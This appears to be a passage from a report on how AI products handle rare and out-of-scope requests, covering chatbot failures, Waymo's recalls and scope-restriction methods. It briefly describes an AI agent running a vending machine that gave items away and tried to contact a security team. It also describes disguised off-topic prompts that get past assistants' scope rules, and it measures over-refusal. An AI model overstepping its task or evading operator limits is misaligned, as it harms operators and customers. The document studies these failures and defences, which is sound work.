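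These cases are harder in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. Risk can also build up across separate chats that each look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry relevant facts from one chat to the next. It reports that safe responses in the company's tests of suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39% across conversations and by 50% within long ones. A random sample of traffic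 would test little of this, since more than 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one question and one answer.

### What people type into scoped products

A company can decide what its assistant is for, but customers can type anything into a free text box. The best public measurements of what they type come from *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020), which collected the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. Annotators labelled each message with one of the purposes the chatbot supported, or as out of scope.

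| Chatbot's business | Supported purposes | First messages | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 21 | 397 | 166 (42%) |
| Fitness supplements | 28 | 991 | 539 (54%) |
| Online gaming | 59 | 983 | 708 (72%) |

Overall, about 60% of the messages were out of scope. Few of the published examples were as unrelated to the business as asking a bank for a poem. Customers asked the supplement shop whether a diabetic could take a product, and asked the mattress shop how it could deliver during a Covid lockdown. These were reasonable questions, but nobody had prepared answers to them. All four commercial systems in the study mistook the lockdown question for a request to check a postcode.

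Customers strayed from the subject less often than the 60% figure suggests, because Arora and colleagues counted every message in mixed languages or a non-Latin script as out of scope, even if its purpose was routine. It was also unclear which messages were in scope. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of labels, and domain experts had to settle the rest.

These are small samples from older chatbots, and there is little public data to replace them. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) tested a method on 6,492 messages from its developers' own assistant, but still used HINT3 for public comparison. The banking questions that Li and colleagues used can't show what share of the questions banks receive is out of scope, because the collection contains only in-scope questions.

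*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem on an IBM platform that more than 10,000 customers use to build assistants. The paper separates unrelated requests from related but unsupported ones, which are harder to recognise. For example, a phone shop's assistant that only takes orders may not support a question about the latest Samsung Galaxy, but that question looks much more like a valid order than a question about galaxies of stars does.

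### DPD and Air Canada

Older chatbots could only choose among prepared replies, so an off-topic message usually produced an irrelevant answer, whereas a language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD who had failed to get help with a missing parcel persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A working limit on topics could have prevented the poem without removing anything a delivery customer needs, but it would not have helped the customer find the parcel.

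Air Canada's chatbot failed on a question it was meant to answer. When passenger Jake Moffatt asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, the chatbot wrongly indicated that Moffatt could claim the reduction after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) recounts the airline's argument that the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer could not be expected to know that some parts of the site were more accurate than others. New York City's chatbot for businesses later made similar mistakes about the city's own rules.

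A filter for off-topic requests would rightly have let Moffatt's question through. Restricting the answers instead might have helped. Stanley and Lettie suggest answering high-stakes questions with replies that staff have approved in advance and leaving the rest to the language model. That would work for bereavement fares if the airline anticipated the question, kept the approved reply up to date, and recognised the question however a grieving customer phrased it.

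## Limiting the task: operating conditions, permitted actions and intended use

Designers can rule out many rare inputs in advance. DPD's chatbot could write a poem about the company because it accepted any text and could produce any text. A form with only a parcel number box and four buttons could not have written one, whichever model ran behind it. Designers can restrict who uses a product, the conditions it operates in, the form of its inputs, the outputs it can produce and the actions it can take.

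### What each limit removes

Restricting who can use a product removes many requests from people who don't know what it is for. A company that gave the HINT3 chatbots only to its trained staff would probably see far fewer out-of-scope messages than the public sent. The requests that remain may be harder on average, since staff can answer the easy questions themselves. Results from one group of users may not hold for another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

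Operating conditions include place, time, weather, language and the other software a product connects to. A tax assistant limited to one country and one tax year does not have to handle foreign or outdated rules. But it can still receive rare questions that meet both conditions, such as one about someone who died halfway through that year.

Replacing a free text box with a form removes poems, pasted documents, mixed languages and most hidden commands, but rare combinations of ordinary values remain. A form with ten fields and ten options in each allows 10 billion combinations. People whose situation fits none of the options can't explain it as they could in a text box, and may pick the nearest option, which makes an unusual case look like a common one. Similarly, requiring a standard photograph of a patch of skin controls the format of the input but not what is on the skin.

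Restricting outputs addresses the rare, strange responses that a model can give to ordinary requests. The tightest restriction is a fixed set of labels. When the model picks its next word, the software can set the probability of everything outside the permitted labels to zero and rescale the rest. The model then can't swear or invent a policy, but it can still choose the wrong label. Rescaling can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the model gave "block card" 2%, "replace card" 1% and everything else 97%, the two permitted labels would end up with 67% and 33%. Adding a "none of these" label reduces this problem.

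A looser restriction allows the system to output only quotations from an approved source, and ordinary software can check these quotations word for word. Under this restriction, Air Canada's chatbot could not have invented a refund rule, as it could in free text, but it could still have quoted the wrong rule, or the right rule without its exceptions.

Limits on actions mainly reduce the harm from rare inputs, not their number. A bank's assistant that can block cards but not move money may misunderstand a message badly and still do little damage. In the vending machine experiment, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A software rule that rejected any price below cost would have stopped this without improving Claude's judgment. Limiting the size of each action is not enough if an agent can repeat the action, since a hundred refunds of $50 cost as much as one of $5,000. Financial firms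 cap automated trades for similar reasons. Removing a tool can also remove inputs. An agent that can't browse the internet will never read a web page containing hidden commands.

### Operational design domains

The engineering association SAE International defines the operational design domain in J3016, its standard on driving automation, as the conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. These conditions can limit weather, geography and time of day, or require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent.

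Under J3016, a level 3 system that reaches the edge of its domain should ask a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A level 4 system, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. The manufacturer decides how wide the domain is, so a shuttle on one private road and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to how many rare situations a vehicle will meet.

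A similar statement for a bank's assistant might list the languages, countries and account types the bank has tested it on, and describe how the assistant handles requests that fall outside that list.

### Intended use and intended purpose

In the United States, the intended use of software largely determines whether it counts as a medical device and what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before sale. FDA regulations define intended use by the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, which the agency can infer from labels, advertisements and the circumstances of sale. A company's knowledge that doctors use its cleared device for something else does not by itself change the intended use.

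An intended use limits what a company may claim about a product, but the product may still accept inputs outside that use. Software cleared to read adults' X-rays may return a result for a child's unless its designers have added a check. An operational design domain has the same weakness if nothing in the system enforces it.

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Because it includes these conditions, intended purpose is closer to an operational design domain than the American concept is. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers some out-of-scope inputs.

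Most of the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

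General-purpose models fit awkwardly into this scheme because they have no single purpose. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for them, based on a model's breadth and power. The rules for high-risk systems depend on the product's purpose, so a scoped product built on a general model can fall under both sets of rules. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk product, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider.

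Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that developers can meaningfully bound a system when they deploy it, and that this assumption is brittle for agents. The vending machine's purpose, for example, was modest and clearly stated, yet Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. The stated purpose prevented neither action, although a restriction on whom Claude could contact would have blocked the attempt to reach the security team.

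### Waymo's crash record and its wider domain

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, is an example of an operator that has widened and narrowed its domain with thousands of vehicles in use. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at the company, found that its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company now claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

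These averages can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly, and they count only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents that led California to ban it from freeways, so those incidents would not appear in its crash record.

Waymo's permitted operating domain grew considerably in late 2025. Until then, the company could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On November 21, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider domain, which includes San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. In the letter, Waymo asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the wider domain. The CPUC approved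 the plan in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

Waymo also began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. It had already driven on California's freeways for years, according to a spokesperson cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A year later it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in five.

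| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for some flooded roads | Limits based on weather and maps, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
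| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Software update |

### Flooded roads

Waymo began service in San Antonio in late February 2026. That April, storms swept away one of its cars, which had no passengers, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes an encounter on April 20 on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, in which the software detected water that might be impassable but the car slowed and kept going.

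The same day, Waymo narrowed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It could do this quickly because it owns every vehicle. Despite the restrictions, heavy rain stranded another car in Atlanta in May. By September, when passengers in San Antonio could ride again, Waymo had updated its weather alerts and floodwater detection software.

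*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on the city's flooded streets in November and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended service there. Five days later it paused service across the Bay Area again, this time before the expected flooding. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the forecast combined severe storms with the highest tides of the year. The San Antonio incidents came soon after Waymo entered that city, but San Francisco was already one of its larger markets.

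### Freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to identify closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The filing attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

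Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

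These incidents were rare. In late 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If it continued at that rate, eleven incidents in 40 days would be fewer than one per 100,000 rides. The rate would be higher per freeway ride, and higher still per ride that encountered a closed lane. The incidents also came in clusters, such as the seven on May 18. Cars that run the same software may repeat the same mistake at the same cones, so a fleet's miles are not fully independent evidence.

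California's DMV acted after two incidents in early November. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The first time Hogan encountered one, it was confusing, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police.

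The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban covered both driverless testing and passenger service, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo then halted freeway service in its other markets too, and on November 19 it filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to stop driving on freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

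### What narrowing could not remove

For closed freeway lanes, narrowing the domain worked better than improving the software. The June update didn't fully fix the problem, which returned within months, but a car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Passengers have slower trips as a result, and there are no driverless freeway trips to provide evidence of whether the software has improved.

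Other rare events occur on ordinary streets, where the same remedy would end the service. Waymo's second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update for this on November 6.

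School buses are a similar case. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect in Waymo's software to versions released from August 20, 2025 until a new version on November 5, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. An operator can't avoid school buses by restricting the map without excluding most of a city, and if it avoided school hours, its cars would still meet buses on field trips.

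### Widening the scope step by step

Waymo takes a common approach to expansion. It starts with a narrow scope, collects evidence, and widens the scope when the evidence is good enough, moving from closed courses to phased testing on public roads. An airline could do the same with a language model by letting it answer baggage questions first, then change bookings, then issue refunds.

Expanding a system's scope in stages limits the damage from early mistakes and lets operators reuse evidence about situations common to the old and new scopes, such as pedestrians crossing at a junction. But results without failures in the old scope are little evidence of how the system will handle hazards found only in the new one. For example, a self-driving car could drive on city streets for years without meeting a freeway closure.

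A pilot in the new scope may also be too small to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 encounters a confusing lane closure and the car handles one in ten of these wrongly, so that it makes this mistake once in 100,000 trips. A pilot of 30,000 trips has a 74% chance of recording no such mistake, and by the rule of three, recording none shows only that the rate is below one in 10,000. If the operator then expands to 500,000 freeway trips a month, it should expect five mistakes a month. Waymo's years of earlier freeway driving probably supplied far more evidence than this, yet the problem became apparent only after public service began.

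Collecting evidence on each hazard separately would make the argument stronger. Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Tests with deliberately confusing arrangements of cones could provide more of this evidence than millions of uneventful miles. But these tests only help with hazards that developers think to include, and they could easily leave out something as unusual as a traffic break.

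Widening a system's scope step by step also depends on being able to reverse a step. Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within a day, and the freeway incidents it learned from caused no reported injuries. The argument for this approach is weaker for products whose first serious failure could kill someone, or whose customers could not manage if the operator withdrew a feature overnight.

### Recognising the boundary

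Limiting a system's scope protects people only if something detects when the system is about to leave that scope. Some boundaries are easy to enforce. Software can compare a planned route with a map and reject any road marked as a freeway. It can also reject a user without a login or an action that isn't on a list. These checks don't require the AI to interpret anything, but a situation may still call for something they forbid. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use.

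Weather limits depend on forecasts and on knowing which streets flood, while construction limits depend on records of planned closures, which may not match where workers have placed the cones. In the May incidents, the cars had to recognise the boundary with their own sensors and software, which are likely to misread rare inputs such as an unusual arrangement of cones. A car must also respond correctly to what it recognises, and the car in the April flood detected the water but drove on.

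Outsiders can sometimes set the limits on where a system operates. Under California's updated regulations, described by the Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. This works only after an official learns of the danger and issues the order, so the first cars to arrive still have to handle the danger on their own.

Some limits on language-model products are also easier to enforce than others. A bank, for example, can enforce "only logged-in customers" or "no transfers" with ordinary code, but enforcing "only questions about cards" requires judging what each message means. If the bank uses another model for this, that model will also face rare messages that it may misjudge.

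## Detecting and refusing requests outside the scope

A bank that wants its assistant to answer only questions about cards can tell the model what to refuse, put a separate filter in front of it, train it to refuse, alter its internal workings, or check each answer against a mathematical limit. These methods run roughly from the loosest constraint to the tightest. Test results don't always follow that order, because they also depend on how capable the model is and what the testers count as off-topic.

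Earlier assistants relied on intent classification, in which software sorts each message into one of a fixed list of purposes and returns the matching reply. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), Larson, Mahendran and colleagues tested whether such software could recognise messages that fit none of the purposes. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 queries covering 150 purposes and 1,200 queries outside them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They tried adding a 151st category for everything else, rejecting messages when the classifier's confidence was low, and first running a separate check for whether a message was in scope. The best classifier usually sorted at least 96% of supported queries correctly, but no method caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary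 Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

Low confidence is an unreliable sign that a message is out of scope. Qian and colleagues, who worked on IBM's platform for building assistants, give the example of a customer who asks to talk to an agent about a retirement account. The message fits two supported purposes, so the classifier splits its confidence between them and may reject a valid request. They addressed this by measuring how far each message is from the nearest training example and reducing the classifier's confidence more for messages that were farther away. This caught 79% of out-of-scope messages, compared with 65% for a confidence threshold alone, with about the same accuracy on supported messages.

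### Instructions in the system prompt

With a language model, the simplest method is to list the permitted and forbidden subjects in the system prompt. Lei and colleagues tested this in OffTopicEval by writing system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt also contained sample refusals and rules for resisting attempts to override it. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions in English and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers then reworded the exam questions to look on-topic and asked them again.

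The benchmark's score combines acceptance of in-scope questions with refusal of the others. Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions, and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones. Its average refusal rate was therefore 64.01%. The score is the harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal, which is low if either of them is low:

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

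| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
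| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The score is a poor guide for a company choosing a model. Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B but refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions. Few businesses would accept that to keep customers from getting answers to disguised exam questions. The off-topic questions also differ from most of what customers asked the HINT3 chatbots, which was close to the business but which nobody had prepared for. A model that refuses a physics question may still answer one about a product the company doesn't sell.

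An assistant that has answered one off-topic request may become more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues had several models accept a disguised off-topic request while acting as a human resources assistant, then sent another, either plain or disguised. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain requests fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain requests, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

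The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each user message, either to disregard the preceding text and focus on the system prompt or to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The system-prompt reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised requests from 4% to 85%, while its acceptance of in-scope questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests rose from 63% to 73% with the same reminder and to 75% with the simplifying one. But with the system-prompt reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of in-scope questions, down from 97%, as its refusals of disguised requests rose from 37% to 94%.

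The newest of these models date from 2025. More recent models follow individual rules well but have trouble when several apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as assistants for 30 invented companies. It compared five of them on requests that involved one company rule and requests that combined several. These models mishandled 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule requests and 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate on the combined requests.

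A customer with diabetes may ask a food company's assistant about lunch options. The company lets the assistant describe its products but not give personal medical advice, so the assistant should answer only part of the question. The models tested usually refused too much or said too much. Requests that involve more than one rule are common, making up 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in use.

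Liu and colleagues also tried 90 questions of this kind on three cities' public chatbots, which got 44 wrong. They designed the questions to combine rules and used a language model to judge the answers, so these figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary traffic. The results do show a limit of any filter that must accept or reject a whole message. If the filter rejects the diabetic customer's question, the customer loses the permitted part of the answer, and if it accepts, the company depends on the model to leave out the rest.

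### A separate classifier

A separate classifier can judge each message without the influence of earlier mistakes in the conversation. However, if it reads only the latest message, it can't interpret a follow-up such as "10 more".

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe a filter they built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It reads the system prompt together with the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is irrelevant to the prompt. One filter can therefore serve many products, and each operator can set the probability above which its product refuses. A developer has no real user messages before launch, so the researchers had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and messages, and used some of them for training and testing.

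On 17,201 test pairs, about half of them off-topic, the best version of the filter caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of its rejections were correct. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse caught 97%, and 94% of its rejections were correct. The filter's main advantage on this test was fewer false refusals. The figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 1% of legitimate messages, compared with about 6% for GPT-4o.

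As in the earlier example of detecting users in crisis, a filter's precision (the share of its rejections that are correct) falls when the messages it should reject are rare. If only 1% of a product's messages were off-topic, about half of this filter's rejections would be correct, compared with more than 99% if 60% were off-topic, as in HINT3. A company therefore needs to estimate how much of its own traffic is off-topic before it can judge a filter by its published precision.

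Real messages may also be harder than the invented ones. Chua and colleagues got similar results on messages written by other companies' models, but they tested mainly in English and acknowledge that real usage might differ significantly. When they paired harmful requests from an existing benchmark with randomly chosen system prompts, the version that had done best on the invented data caught 83% of the requests, and another design caught 99%.

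Topic filters also miss questions that are on the right subject but that the product's documents don't answer. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such questions from 2,000 news articles. They had a language model list an article's claims, hid some of them, and asked the model to guess what was missing. They then turned guesses that the article didn't support into questions. One question was why the Vikings, an American football team, had drafted Justin Jefferson, which the article never discussed. To catch such questions, an assistant such as GOV.UK Chat, which answers from stored guidance, would need to compare them with the retrieved page and not only with the product's purpose.

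### Fine-tuning on requests to accept and reject

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of ways to restrict a model, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose some tasks for the model to accept and others for it to reject. One method was ordinary fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The model learned to answer the accepted tasks normally and to say "I cannot answer that" to the rejected ones. In preference training, it saw both responses to each request and learned which to prefer.

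The researchers also tested three methods, explained below, that use the model's internal state. The most useful test was on types of task that appeared in neither set, since a developer can't list everything users might ask. The table shows the results for a model restricted to language tasks, such as summarising and writing stories, and for one restricted to mathematics and programming.

| Method | Language: in-scope rejected | Language: unseen types rejected | Maths: in-scope rejected | Maths: unseen types rejected |
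|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

Every method except the system prompt rejected at least 95% of requests from the task types it had learned to reject. On unseen types, the fine-tuned language model rejected only 28%, fewer than the system prompt alone, although the rate varied widely across task types. A developer who tested fine-tuning only on the types it had learned to reject would conclude that it worked almost perfectly.

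The variety of the rejected examples largely explains this. The language model's reject set contained only mathematics and programming, so training on it was unlikely to teach the model to reject other subjects. When Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of rejected task in another experiment, fine-tuning improved greatly and overtook circuit breakers, which had done better when variety was low. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128. A bank fine-tuning its assistant should therefore probably collect a few examples each of many kinds of unwanted request, including questions about banking services it doesn't offer.

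Fine-tuning also raised the language model's average score on the tasks it was supposed to do from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model had practised those tasks too. The researchers could also make the scope quite precise, for example by having the model summarise news but not other texts.

### Reading and changing the model's internal state

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A probe is a small network trained to decide from these numbers whether to accept the request, without changing the model itself. In the comparison above, probes rejected over 90% of unseen task types, but in one case they also rejected 19% of legitimate requests. Probes did worse with smaller models.

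Circuit breakers change the model itself. If h is the model's internal state for a request before training and h′ is the state afterwards, training has two goals:

- For accepted requests, keep the state the same by minimising ‖h − h′‖².
- For rejected requests, make the new state point in an unrelated direction by minimising max(0, cos(h, h′)).

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the model has lost the state it would have used to write its usual answer, so the answer breaks down. Yunis and colleagues found that circuit breakers resisted adversarial prompts better than fine-tuning did. They suggest this is because circuit breakers alter the model's representation of the whole request, while fine-tuning mainly alters the end of it. But small changes in training length could greatly change the results. They recommend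 starting with fine-tuning and probes unless the available reject examples have little variety.

Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state each time it runs, without retraining the model. Lei and colleagues calculated these numbers by comparing the model's state under its normal instructions with its state under reversed instructions. Scores rose by 3 to 17 points in tests with three small models. With Qwen-3 4B as a bank assistant, for example, refusals of disguised requests rose from 24% to 45%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 91%.

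*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports more favourable results for models that take both images and text. With only 200 training examples, its steering method beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. A baseline that gave the model a persona had refusal rates near zero in some settings. Together with the results for circuit breakers, this suggests that methods that act on internal states are most useful when a developer has few training examples.

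### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

None of these methods guarantees how a model will respond to a prompt that nobody has tested. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose an algorithm called VALID that gives such a guarantee by checking answers instead of requests. It uses a general model, L, to write the answers, and a much smaller guide model, G, trained only on text from the product's domain. The guide gives very low probability to text on other subjects. For each prompt x, the algorithm works as follows:

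1. The general model writes a candidate answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability that the general model gives this answer to this prompt. It also calculates G(y), the probability that the guide produces the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the product shows the answer. The developer chooses k, and a lower value makes the test stricter.
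4. Otherwise, the software discards the answer and tries again, up to T times. If every candidate fails, the product declines to answer.

The probability that the product gives any particular answer y is then at most:

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

In one attempt, the general model writes y with probability L(y|x), and y can pass the test only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). So the chance of delivering y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y) in one attempt and at most T times that in T attempts. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

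For a 20-token answer with k = 3 and one attempt, the test lets the general model's average probability per token be up to 2³, or eight, times the guide's. If the general model gives each token a probability of 0.5, an on-topic answer whose tokens each get 0.1 from the guide has a ratio of five and passes, while an off-topic answer whose tokens each get 0.01 has a ratio of 50 and fails. An attacker could look for a prompt that makes the general model less likely to write the off-topic answer, so that the ratio falls below eight, but then the model would almost never write it. The probability of that answer is at most 2⁶⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about one in 10²².

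Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions. They used a general model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million, trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic examples were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography. When they set k so that the product wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a limit below one in 10 billion.

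To guarantee that every off-topic answer in the test had a probability below one in 100,000, the product had to reject more of the legitimate medical answers, about 15%. The researchers also used a benchmark of medical research questions, counting a question as correct only if the general model chose the right option and the filter would have let the reference answer through. The score was 73.4% without the filter, 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000, and 47.7% with a limit of one in 10 billion.

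These limits apply to each unwanted answer separately, not to the chance of getting any unwanted answer. That chance could be as high as the sum of the limits, and there are far too many possible answers to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, most of them meaningless. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year should aim for a limit of about one in a billion. That calculation covers only one specific answer. If there were 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase the same bad advice, the system could give that advice up to 1,000 times as often as the limit allows for a single phrasing.

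The researchers can't list every unwanted answer, so they check the limit on a finite sample. The formula also gives a limit for each answer outside the sample, but that limit may be higher than any in the test. Short answers are a particular concern because even the guide may assign them a fairly high probability. The prompt isn't part of the guide's input, so text that is on-topic but wrong for the question can also pass. The researchers give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

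VALID also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. The small guide may not distinguish a medical statement from its opposite, since both use similar words. The filter may also reject correct answers about rare cases within the domain. If the guide's training text hardly mentions a disease, the guide will probably give correct answers about that disease a low probability. The medical experiments didn't test rare cases separately.

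*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) puts a statistical limit on the average error of a model that checks another model's outputs. This limit covers the checker's errors as a whole, whereas VALID sets a separate limit for each unwanted answer. VALID's limits hold for any prompt, including an attacker's, but this one holds only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and the monitored model and its instructions stay the same.

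### The cost of false refusals

In the earlier failure-rate example, 99% of requests are common and fail 0.1% of the time, while 1% are rare and fail 20% of the time. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of the rare requests and wrongly rejects 3% of the common ones. The failure rate among accepted requests falls from 0.299% to about 0.11%. Over 10 million incoming requests, failures fall from 29,900 to about 10,600.

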